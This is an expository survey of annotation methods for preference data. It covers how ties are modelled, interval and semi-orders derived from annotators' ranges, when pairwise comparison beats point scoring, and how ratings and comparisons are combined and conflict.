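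Theories of preference had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Luce (1956) dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. In his semiorders, one item beats another only if the gap between them is large enough to notice. If three answers have scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 and people notice only gaps larger than 1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. Luce also allowed the smallest noticeable gap to vary along the scale, so people might, for example, distinguish poor answers more finely than good ones.

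The Rao-Kupper model is essentially a semiorder with noise. Without the noise, judges would call two items about equal whenever the difference between them fell below a threshold. Bradley-Terry has the noise but no threshold, so its judges sometimes pick the wrong item when the difference is small and never call a tie.

Point ratings can't represent such a chain, because all items rated 4 are treated as equal. Pairwise comparisons can preserve it if analysts don't group tied items together or fill in a missing comparison by assuming that two items tie because both tie with another item. Either shortcut would record the first and third answers as equal when annotators can tell them apart.

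### What annotators mean by a tie

Both tie models treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close. In practice, an annotator might call a tie for at least four reasons:

- The responses are equally good, perhaps because they contain the same answer in different words.
- The annotator can't tell which is better, for example because they don't know the subject.
- Each response is better in a different respect, such as one being more accurate and the other clearer.
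- Both are so bad that the annotator sees no point in choosing.

Liu and colleagues give examples of pairs that could plausibly be ties, although they found these pairs through reward models' near-zero score gaps, not through human ties. When a user asked for an outdoor running routine, one response asked what kind of running they liked and the other asked what kind of program they wanted, which is nearly the same answer. When a user wanted to buy a suit, one response asked about price and the other about size, so they were helpful in different ways.

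To learn whether two tied responses are both good or both bad, a team has to ask separately whether either one is acceptable.

The task also affects how often people call ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user queries from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, both models will probably give the same correct answer, even if one is much better at harder tasks.

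The difference between the two chatbots' overall ratings had little effect on how often votes were ties. Ties were less common only in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, where they occurred at 0.89 to 0.96 times the normal rate. This seems to count against the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, at least when each chatbot has a single score for all queries.

Yet *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were concentrated among closely matched models. Across pairs with many votes, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the size of the preference. The two results may be compatible. Queries vary so much that model ratings barely predict whether a given vote will be a tie, but averaging over many votes for the same pair removes most of that variation. The second analysis also measured closeness from each pair's own votes instead of from overall ratings. A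 single tie is therefore weak evidence that two chatbots are equally capable, and a high tie rate over many varied queries is better evidence.

### How instructions change the number of ties

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of 13,952 human comparisons of arguments. People called ties in 14.4% of judgements about logic, 15.6% about dialectic and 17.6% about rhetoric. AI judges called far more ties in some configurations, where their tie rate could be 63% when the prompt included worked examples, 70% without them and 74% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Larger models called fewer ties.

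*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows that an instruction with a sensible purpose can turn real differences into ties. AI judges tend to favour answers that display citations. When two answers to factual questions had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with added citations 85.8% of the time, even though it could have called a tie. Stricter instructions to ignore citations suppressed this preference, and a tie was the right result for those pairs.

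The researchers then used 100 pairs of correct answers. In each pair, one answer had citations but omitted or weakened a necessary step in its reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the answer with fuller reasoning in 91 of these pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and they called the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, which required ties, the rate at which GPT-5.5 chose the fuller answer fell from 100% to 2%.

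The judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so testing them on obvious errors would not have revealed the problem. On another 100 pairs with only slight differences, human annotators also mostly called ties, so the judges' ties there were reasonable.

A two-step procedure recovered most of the loss. The first step rewrote each answer without its citations and noted any missing reasoning, and the second compared the rewritten answers. The judges then chose the fuller answer at least 96.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the judging may already happen in the first step, since it lists what is missing.

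They didn't test whether people respond to instructions in the same way. But a guideline that tells human annotators to call a tie unless one answer is clearly better could easily have a similar effect. Including some pairs with a known moderate difference would show whether it did.

### When choices don't fit Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply when preferences are combined. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 80% of the time, the model requires odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94%. People might actually prefer A to C only 80% of the time. That wouldn't be irrational, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three figures. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C.

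Preferences can also form a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when people judge different pairs on different qualities. They might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its tone.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that training in such cases finds scores that make the predicted preferences as close as possible, on average, to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

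The weighting lets whoever selects the pairs influence the ranking. Suppose each preference in the cycle holds 80% of the time. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, A, B and C get equal scores, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If they see A and B together ten times as often as either other pair, the fitted ranking becomes A, then C, then B. The model then gets two of the three pairs backwards, since people prefer C to A and B to C. Showing B and C together most often would put B first instead.

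More data doesn't solve this. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted Bradley-Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't, even though the scores approached the same target in both cases. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) proposes a model that can represent cycles directly, and notes that the distortion is worst when the data contain only wins and losses.

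The standard tie models can also fit poorly when annotators disagree with each other. If annotators split evenly but each is sure, as in case P earlier, hardly any of them choose the tie option, which reveals the dispute. The models can't represent such a pair with one shared $\nu$, because they predict the most ties when wins are evenly split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that binary comparisons alone can't identify the different types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

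A team can sometimes anticipate misfit from how it produces its pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model always fits if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources, such as a strong and a weak generator. If someone instead makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the model may still fit, but this isn't guaranteed.

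## Deriving comparisons from ranges

An annotator who marks ranges for two items has also, in effect, compared them. If one range lies wholly above the other, its item is greater. If the ranges overlap, the items are about equal. Ranges for ten items therefore provide comparisons for all 45 pairs, without anyone judging each pair separately.

The rule suits Goldilocks well because its annotators set each bound by comparing items, so an overlap usually reflects a comparison they made. With an ellipse or a two-handled slider, the annotator may never have compared the two items, in which case an overlap only lets us guess what they would have said.

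### What kind of ordering ranges produce

Suppose an annotator gives comment A the range [1, 4], B [3, 6] and C [5, 8]. A ties with B and B ties with C because their ranges overlap, but C is greater than A because its range begins after A's ends. As with the cups of coffee, "about equal" is not transitive.

Mathematicians call an ordering derived from ranges in this way an interval order. Interval orders allow ranges of different widths, as the title of Fishburn's (1970) *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* indicates, while semiorders require every range to have the same width. Unequal widths matter when one item is much more ambiguous than the rest. If three comments have the ranges [1, 2], [4, 5] and [7, 8], the annotator ranks them clearly, but a fourth comment at [1, 8] ties with all of them. A semiorder can't represent this, because if all the ranges had the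 same width and the fourth overlapped both the lowest and the highest, the middle range would also overlap one of those two.

One annotator's ranges can't produce some patterns of answers. They can't produce a cycle, because if A lies wholly above B and B wholly above C, then A lies wholly above C. They also can't place A wholly above B and C wholly above D without placing either A wholly above D or C wholly above B. If D's upper bound is no higher than B's, then A lies wholly above D because it lies wholly above B. If B's upper bound is the lower one, C lies wholly above B by the same argument.

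People who compare items directly can easily break this rule. Someone might clearly prefer one joke to another and one legal summary to another, but answer "about equal" whenever they compare a joke with a summary. Ranges put all four items on one scale, so at least one of those ties would have to become a preference.

### Overlap is the strictest rule

Two ranges can be compared in other ways. *Representing preferences using intervals* (Öztürk, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2009) shows that four rules are possible under some basic requirements, one of which is that a clearer separation can never weaken a preference. The table applies each rule to two pairs of ranges.

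| The first item is greater if | [3, 6] against [1, 4] | [2, 8] against [4, 5] |
|---|---|---|
| its whole range is higher (the overlap rule) | about equal | about equal |
| both of its bounds are higher | greater | about equal |
| its lower bound is higher | greater | less |
| its upper bound is higher | greater | greater |

The overlap rule produces the most ties, and whether those ties are sensible depends on what the ranges mean. Suppose each item's true value is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, independently of the other item's. The item at [3, 6] then has a 94% chance of having a higher true value than the one at [1, 4], but the overlap rule counts them as about equal. The rule is easier to defend when the bounds come from comparisons, as in Goldilocks.

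### From several annotators to a distribution

With several annotators, an analyst applies the rule to each person's ranges and counts the answers. If three of five annotators place X's range wholly above Y's, one places it wholly below and one gives overlapping ranges, the distribution is 60% "greater", 20% "less" and 20% "about equal".

Chen and colleagues compared this method with two ways of getting a distribution from point ratings. The simpler one compares each annotator's two ratings directly and counts the results. It treats even the smallest difference as real, so it almost never gives a tie on a continuous scale. The other pools everyone's ratings of each item into a 95% confidence interval for the average and calls two items about equal if their intervals overlap. This treats all disagreement as ambiguity and gives one answer for the whole group.

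The earlier item with ratings of 2, 2, 8 and 8 shows the problem. In case P, the annotators split into two confident groups, while in case Q, every annotator would accept anything from 1 to 9. Suppose again that they compare this item with one that everyone places at exactly 5. In both cases, the confidence interval for the four ratings runs from about 1.6 to 8.4.

| Method | Case P (less / equal / greater) | Case Q (less / equal / greater) |
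|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 50% / 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Raw point ratings | 50% / 0% / 50% | 50% / 0% / 50% |
| Confidence intervals | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

Of the three methods, only ranges get both P and Q right. Raw ratings get Q wrong, and confidence intervals get P wrong. However, the example is designed to favor ranges, and real annotators' responses are messier.

### How well ranges predicted direct comparisons

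In their third study, Chen and colleagues tested the three methods on the toxicity of 100 comments and on how filling 80 pictured meals looked. They divided the items into groups of ten, and five annotators marked ranges for each group using the full Goldilocks tool. Separate workers compared all 45 pairs in each group directly. They saw one item next to a list of others and marked each of the others as greater, less or about equal. Their answers served as the ground truth for testing the other methods.

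The researchers measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. If neighbouring answers are one step apart, a distance of 0.33 is like moving a third of the annotators from "greater" to "about equal". In the example above, each wrong answer has a distance of 1.

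| | Ranges | Raw point ratings | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, toxicity | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.451 |
| Distance, meals | 0.424 | 0.449 | 0.597 |
| Pairs wrongly merged, toxicity | 22.1% | – | 43.5% |
| Pairs wrongly merged, meals | 30.9% | – | 68.1% |

The wrongly merged pairs are those that the direct comparisons distinguished but the method called about equal.

Ranges came closest in both tasks, but they beat raw ratings by only 9% for toxicity and 6% for meals. Chen and colleagues don't report a significance test for these differences. The 450 pairs of comments and 360 pairs of meals are not independent, because each item appears in nine pairs and the same five people supplied all the ranges for a group. With only ten groups of comments and eight of meals, gains this small could be due to chance.

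No one seems to have replicated the result, either. Chen's dissertation repeats the figures without adding a test. Chen and Zhang later collected more ranges, but used the overlap between them to measure agreement about a single item, not to compare items.

A distance of 0.332 is also hard to judge as good or bad. Suppose half of a population would call a pair "greater" and the other half "about equal". Two panels of five people from that population would differ by 0.25 on average, just by chance. Some of the error in the table is therefore probably sampling noise that no method could remove. Comparing two panels of direct judges would have shown how much.

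### Were the ranges responsible for the gain?

The annotators who marked ranges saw text labels and example items, but those who gave point ratings saw only text labels. In the first Goldilocks study, example anchors alone reduced disagreement by 13% on the same two tasks. The gain over raw ratings could therefore come partly or entirely from the anchors. Chen and colleagues had already collected point ratings with example anchors, so comparing those ratings with the ranges would have been a fairer test.

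Raw ratings were also at a disadvantage because they could almost never produce a tie. An easy fix is to count two ratings as about equal when they differ by less than a threshold. *Ties Matter* (2023) uses this approach to evaluate automatic metrics, with a threshold tuned to the data, and includes a baseline that calls every pair a tie. Study 3 used neither a threshold nor an all-ties baseline. Setting a threshold for the point ratings would take only a small sample of direct pairwise comparisons.

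This missing baseline matters because a fixed threshold turns each annotator's ratings into a semiorder with the same margin for every item, while ranges let the margin vary between items. If ranges outperform ratings that use a well-chosen threshold, that would be good evidence that the individual widths are worth collecting. Outperforming ratings that use no threshold might only show that allowing ties is useful.

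### Why confidence intervals are easy to beat

The gains over confidence intervals are much larger, at 26% and 29%, but checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to decide whether two items differ. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common mistake the belief that overlap means no significant difference. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, explain that requiring that two 95% intervals not overlap is like running a test with an error rate below 1%. Matching the usual 5% test requires comparing 84% intervals.

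The ratings from the first Goldilocks study show how strict it is to require that 95% intervals not overlap. With the average standard error for meals, 0.064, two items must be about 0.25 apart to meet this requirement, while an ordinary test would need a gap of about 0.18. The average annotator used only 60% of the scale for meals, so 0.25 is a large part of the scale they used. It's not surprising that this method merged 68.1% of the pairs that people could tell apart.

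Confidence intervals also shrink as more people rate an item, because they show how precisely the group has measured the average. Four times as many annotators would roughly halve the interval's width. A measure of ambiguity shouldn't shrink with the number of raters, since a photograph that is too dark to make out doesn't get clearer when more people look at it.

The figures for wrongly merged pairs are also limited because they count errors in only one direction. A method that never called a tie would merge no pairs and score perfectly. Chen and colleagues don't report how often ranges separated items that people had called about equal, so it is unclear whether ranges produced the right ties or just fewer of them.

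The direct comparisons are an imperfect standard too, because people differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts who called more ties also agreed less with the group's ranking, which suggests that some of the items they called tied were actually different. If the direct judges in study 3 had called ties more readily, fewer of the pairs that the ranges merged would have counted as mistakes.

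### Range width and disagreement

Study 3 found almost no correlation between range width and disagreement. In both tasks, R² was below 0.01, so range width explained less than 1% of the variation in disagreement.

The data give slight evidence that the widths weren't just noise. For meals, people disagreed most about the least filling dishes, yet their ranges for those dishes were no wider than for others. Chen and colleagues suggest that each annotator was confident about which foods weren't filling, but that different annotators had different foods in mind. For toxicity, disagreement and range width were both smaller near the ends of the scale. That is weaker evidence, because a range near the end has less room to extend.

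### What the extra information costs

Chen and colleagues measured the median time per annotator for ten items, including training.

| Task | Point ratings | Ranges | All 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 238 s | 592.5 s | 502 s |
| Meals | 307.5 s | 429.5 s | 513.5 s |

Ranges took about 2.5 times as long as point ratings for toxicity and 1.4 times as long for meals. The slowdown may be greater for toxicity because annotators have to read the comments used as anchors, while they can take in a picture of a meal at a glance.

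According to the paper, Goldilocks is 20–48% more efficient than collecting both point ratings and all the pairs. For toxicity, collecting both takes 740 seconds, and ranges take 20% less time. But a team that wanted only the comparisons would spend 18% more time on ranges than on the pairs themselves for toxicity, and 16% less for meals.

The balance changes with more items because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ranges. If the time per range and per pair stayed the same, one annotator would need roughly these times for toxicity:

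| Comments | Point ratings | Ranges | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 min | 5 min | 2 min |
| 10 | 4 min | 10 min | 8 min |
| 20 | 8 min | 20 min | 35 min |
| 50 | 20 min | 49 min | 3.8 h |
| 100 | 40 min | 1.6 h | 15.3 h |

On these assumptions, ranges become faster than comparing all pairs at 12 comments or 9 meals. The crossover might come a little earlier, because annotators train only once and the Goldilocks training probably takes longer. But a crowded scale makes each new item harder to place, which would slow annotators down on large sets, where ranges should have their greatest advantage.

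But almost nobody would compare all 4,950 pairs of 100 comments. If annotators compare only a sample of pairs, the time grows in proportion to the number of items, as it does for ranges. At the speeds above, ranges save time only if each comment would otherwise appear in at least 11 comparisons, or each meal in at least 8. Sampled pairs would probably take longer than the 11 seconds per pair that these workers needed, because the workers could keep one item in mind while they went through a list.

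Sampling can also be expensive. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which annotators repeatedly pick the best and worst items from small sets. The method produced robust rankings but was too expensive for large tasks, so the paper used its results as a target for choosing among cheaper direct rating methods.

A sample of comparisons can be enough to estimate a score for every item, but it leaves most pairs without a direct comparison. Ranges yield a comparison for every pair of items that the same annotator has placed, and they show how many annotators couldn't tell the two apart. They are most useful when a team needs the full distribution of judgments on each pair for many short items, and harder to justify when it only needs a ranking.

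## Accuracy and cost of comparing and of scoring

If comparisons were just sorted point ratings, estimates based on them could never beat the best estimates based on the ratings. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data, for example by sorting it, can't add information about the thing measured. Ratings also seem to carry strictly more information than their order, because the order isn't enough to recover them.

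People don't compare two things by first scoring each one. For example, someone can judge which of two circles is bigger without estimating each area and subtracting. The error in that judgement can be smaller than the combined error of two separate estimates, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Seven tasks, scored and compared

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to enter a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, or to see the items in pairs and pick the larger. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

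Five of the seven tasks had correct answers. Rating advertising taglines and rating search results did not, so their "error" is the share of answers that disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues published a revised table in 2015, with some large changes. Each cell below gives the figure for comparing, then for scoring.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
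| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

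In the 2014 figures, comparing does better than scoring on every task, with a 29-point lead on city distances. In the revised figures, that lead shrinks to 3 points, and scoring does slightly better on taglines. The revised figures are the ones to use, because the later journal version by Shah and the same co-authors keeps them.

Five of the seven revised gaps are only 2 to 4 points. If about 50 workers gave ten answers each, the standard error of a gap would be around 3 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. Comparing clearly beats scoring on circle areas and piano notes. In these tasks, most people can see or hear which of two things is greater but have little practice at putting a number on either.

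Two of the times also changed. The 2014 table had 144 seconds for comparing spelling and 305 seconds for scoring distances, which looks as if somebody had roughly swapped them. In the revised table, scoring took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing. But these times are for whole tasks, and the comparing and scoring versions may not have contained the same number of judgements. Rating ten photographs takes ten judgements, but comparing them takes only five if each photograph appears in one pair. When the Goldilocks workers compared all 45 pairs of ten items, they took longer than people who rated each item once.

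### How much noise comparisons can have

A comparison may be more reliable than a rating, but it has only two possible answers, while a rating can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues calculated the minimax error of each to find out which gives more accurate scores when many judgements are pooled. The minimax error is the worst-case error of the best possible estimation method.

They assume that each rating equals the item's true score plus a Gaussian error of typical size $\sigma_c$. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, with an error of typical size $\sigma_o$ in the perceived difference. If annotators spread $n$ judgements evenly over $d$ items, the expected squared error per item is

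$$\text{scoring: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparing: } C\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Scoring gives each item $n/d$ ratings, and averaging them divides the variance by $n/d$. The error from comparing shrinks at the same rate once $n$ is large enough. Doubling the number of judgements then halves the squared error for either method, so collecting more data does not change which one is more accurate. The choice depends on $C$ and on the noise in a single judgement, which a team can measure in a small pilot using items with known answers.

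The theorem bounds $C$ only very loosely. It places $C$ between $0.0008\kappa$ and $5/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$ and $B$ is the furthest that any item's score can lie from the average. The bounds are tightest when the items' scores are close together compared with the noise, which makes $\kappa$ almost 0.25. Even then, $C$ could be anything from 0.0002 to 80, a factor of 400,000. If $B$ equals $\sigma_o$, the factor is about 570 million.

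With the tightest bounds, $\sigma_o$ must be less than about a ninth of $\sigma_c$ for the theorem to guarantee that comparing is better, and more than about 70 times $\sigma_c$ for it to guarantee that scoring is better. Almost any real task will fall between these thresholds.

In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues prove that the upper and lower bounds grow in the same way for a broader class of models, but they don't specify the constants, so the result doesn't narrow this range numerically. They leave the exact point where one method becomes better to future work. Their simulations suggest that the true constants are between 0 and 9. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later narrowed the range from one side by improving the lower bounds.

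When there are many items, all so close that every comparison is nearly 50–50, the standard large-sample formula gives $C = \pi/4$, or about 0.79. Comparing is then better whenever $\sigma_o$ is below $1.13\,\sigma_c$. If people compared by scoring both items and subtracting, their two errors would combine to give $\sigma_o = 1.41\,\sigma_c$, and scoring would be better, consistent with the sorting argument. Comparing is better only if people's direct comparisons are at least 20% less noisy than subtraction would be. The requirement is stricter when items are far apart, because a comparison with an obvious answer reveals little about the size of the gap.

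Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen workers for three of their tasks, and repeated this 100 times. Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree, and it converts into the share of pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Task | Squared error (comparing / scoring) | Pairs in the right order (comparing / scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 64% / 56% |
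| City distances | 0.168 / 0.330 | 77% / 54% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 76% / 65% |

Comparing gave a better order than scoring in all three tasks, though the squared errors for spelling were nearly equal. The result for distances is hard to reconcile with the revised error rates. If single workers' scores put 80% of pairs in the right order, pooling five workers' scores shouldn't reduce that to 54%. The pooled figures are the same in the 2014 and 2015 papers, so they may still be affected by whatever problem produced the original 46%.

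### Which pairs to compare

The accuracy of comparisons also depends on which pairs annotators see. A poor choice of pairs can make the error grow much faster with the number of items. Shah and colleagues show that the error per item grows in proportion to $d/n$ if annotators compare all pairs equally often. The same holds for a star, in which they compare one central item with every other item, and for some networks that link each item to only a few others.

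In a chain, where annotators compare each item only with its neighbours, the error for $d$ items and $n$ comparisons grows at least as fast as $d^2/n$. Doubling the number of items therefore requires at least four times as many comparisons to keep the same accuracy, instead of twice as many. Two large groups of items joined by a single pair do just as badly, because all information about the difference between the groups comes from comparing that pair.

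The researchers tested five layouts of comparisons, with 140 workers on each of three tasks. Comparing all pairs did best and the chain did worst, which broadly matches the theory. A sparse, well-mixed network is usually the practical choice because it needs only a few comparisons per item. A star needs even fewer different pairs, but it's risky if the central item is much better or worse than the rest, because most comparisons will then have obvious answers.

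### Experts who both rated and compared

Each of Shah's workers either scored or compared, so differences between the two groups could affect the results. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* avoids this by having the same experts do both. Its dataset, PPAINT, covers 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five of the 15 experts judged each category, assessing brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

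Each expert first rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on all five qualities, which gave 3,750 ratings. After a two-day break, the same experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, with ties allowed, which gave 45,900 comparisons.

The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts rank the paintings identically and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, which means the average correlation between two experts' rankings was about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

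The five-level scale is a more likely cause of the gap than differences in how the experts used it. Five levels can't separate 50 paintings, so every expert's ranking contains large blocks of ties. A finer scale might have closed part of the gap. The experts' mean ratings did range from 2.30 to 3.65, but Kendall's W depends only on order, so marking every painting one point lower doesn't change it.

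Experts can also agree on a mistake, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The closest thing to an accuracy test used three broad tiers of quality that the experts had settled by discussion. Rankings from comparisons put three paintings, one from each tier, in the order of their tiers 92% of the time, compared with 86% for ratings.

### Did comparing win because of the extra work?

The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, and more data should produce steadier rankings. According to the paper, two controls equalised the number of judgements and the number of annotators.

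To compare the two methods on the same 612 pairs, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties. They then measured agreement pair by pair, without building rankings. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, but on only 28.7% when the answers came from ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. This is good evidence that experts agree more on a single comparison than on the difference between two ratings. However, the two methods did not require equal work, because each expert's 612 converted answers came from only 50 ratings.

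The control for the number of annotators checks how closely a smaller panel's ranking matches that of all five experts using the same method.

| Experts | Correlation, comparing | Correlation, rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| 3 | 0.947 | 0.910 |

With the same number of experts, comparing gives better results than rating, but each expert spent about seven hours comparing and less than half an hour rating. Three experts' ratings took under an hour and a half in total and had a correlation of 0.910 with a full-panel ranking, while one expert's seven hours of comparisons reached 0.860. These correlations are only roughly comparable because they refer to different full-panel rankings. Still, a team with a fixed budget for expert time might do better to hire more raters. A fairer test would give each expert only as many comparisons as fit into the time they spent rating.

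The team could probably have skipped many of the comparisons. In a trial with an AI model as the judge, rankings from 612 pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with those from all 1,225 pairs, and the correlation had levelled off well before 612.

The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, and the paper acknowledges that already knowing the paintings may have helped them compare. But they had example paintings for each level in view when they rated, which should have made their ratings more consistent.

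The experts spent a total of about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing, an average of 6.7 seconds per rating and 8.5 seconds per comparison. Individual comparisons, which require looking at two paintings, were slower than ratings, whereas Shah's task times suggest they are faster.

### Putting the ranking back on a scale

The comparisons gave the better order but couldn't show whether the best painting deserved a 5 or a 3. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* therefore uses the ratings that experts agreed on to fix the scale, and the comparisons to place everything else:

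1. For each category and quality, the researchers choose up to two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, picking those whose ratings varied least between experts. These three to six paintings become anchors.
2. Every painting starts with 1,500 points under the Elo system, which comes from chess. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and the change is larger when the result is more surprising.
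3. After each pass through all the comparisons, every anchor moves 15% of the way back to a target set by its rating. Targets for neighbouring levels are 400 points apart. If an anchor has a target of 1,900 and the comparisons have pushed it up to 2,000, it moves back to 1,985.
4. After 150 passes, the formula $1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$ converts each painting's points $q$ into a score between 1 and 5. The researchers choose $a$ and $b$ to make the anchors' scores fit their ratings.

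As a check, they repeated the process with Davidson's tie model instead of Elo. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without anchors, the average difference was 0.28 points.

The agreement between Elo and Davidson shows that the choice between them hardly matters, but not that the scores are right. Both methods use the same comparisons and anchors, so an error in those would affect both sets of scores. The researchers also tried several spacings for the anchor targets and adopted 400 points, which gave the closest match between the two methods. Scores near 1 and 5 are the least certain, because no anchors come from those levels. Each category had its own experts, so a 4 for a landscape and a 4 for a figure painting are equivalent only if the panels understood the scale in the same way.

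### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Combining ratings and comparisons makes sense if they measure the same quality. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with 500 pairs of chatbot responses. Workers either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, with ties allowed. The researchers averaged three workers' ratings of each response, rounding to a whole number, and took the majority answer from three workers' comparisons of each pair.

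| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons gave the same answer | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and pairwise comparisons conflict on about 60% of pairs, which they call an inconsistency problem. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* cites the study as showing that the two formats conflict even when the same annotators use both. But the study had 26 workers, 13 for each format, so the human ratings and comparisons apparently came from different people.

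Most of the conflict may therefore be ordinary disagreement. The researchers also measured how well one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%, so ratings matched comparisons about as well as comparisons matched each other. The format may still have had some effect, because two majorities or averages should normally agree more often than one person and a majority do.

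The AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did give both scores and comparisons, and they matched on only 42% of 42,000 pairs. Here too, ties account for most of the mismatches. The researchers asked for every comparison twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the model's preferred response changed. Some of these ties reflect a preference for the first or second position, not a judgement that the responses were equally good. In a smaller test, GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs.

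Whether annotators see two responses together may matter more than whether they rate them or choose between them. When annotators rated both responses in a pair side by side, the ratings ordered the pair differently from separate ratings in 58% of 500 cases. Some of the difference could be noise, because the study doesn't report how often a second set of separate ratings would have differed from the first.

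The workers' explanations suggest one way real conflicts arise. For one instruction, workers who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down for being dense and not following the instruction. A rater judges a response only against the instruction, while someone comparing two responses also notices what the other one lacks.

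To test whether the feedback format affects trained models, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges then compared the chosen responses with those from a stronger model.

| How people judged the result | Gain in win rate, trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, trained on comparisons |
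|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that a model does better when it is judged by the same method used to collect its training data. That model's advantage was 5.9 points under comparisons, about twice the likely standard error, but only 0.7 points under ratings, which is well within chance. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well, namely that training on comparisons worked better and the ratings were too coarse to show it.

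### Scoring several items side by side

Sakaguchi and Van Durme's hybrid method, EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels), shows annotators five items on one screen. Annotators score each item from 0 to 100 and can compare it with the other four.

EASL represents what it knows about each item as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both start at 1. A score $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, adds $s$ to $\alpha$ and $1 - s$ to $\beta$. The estimate for the item is the peak of the curve:

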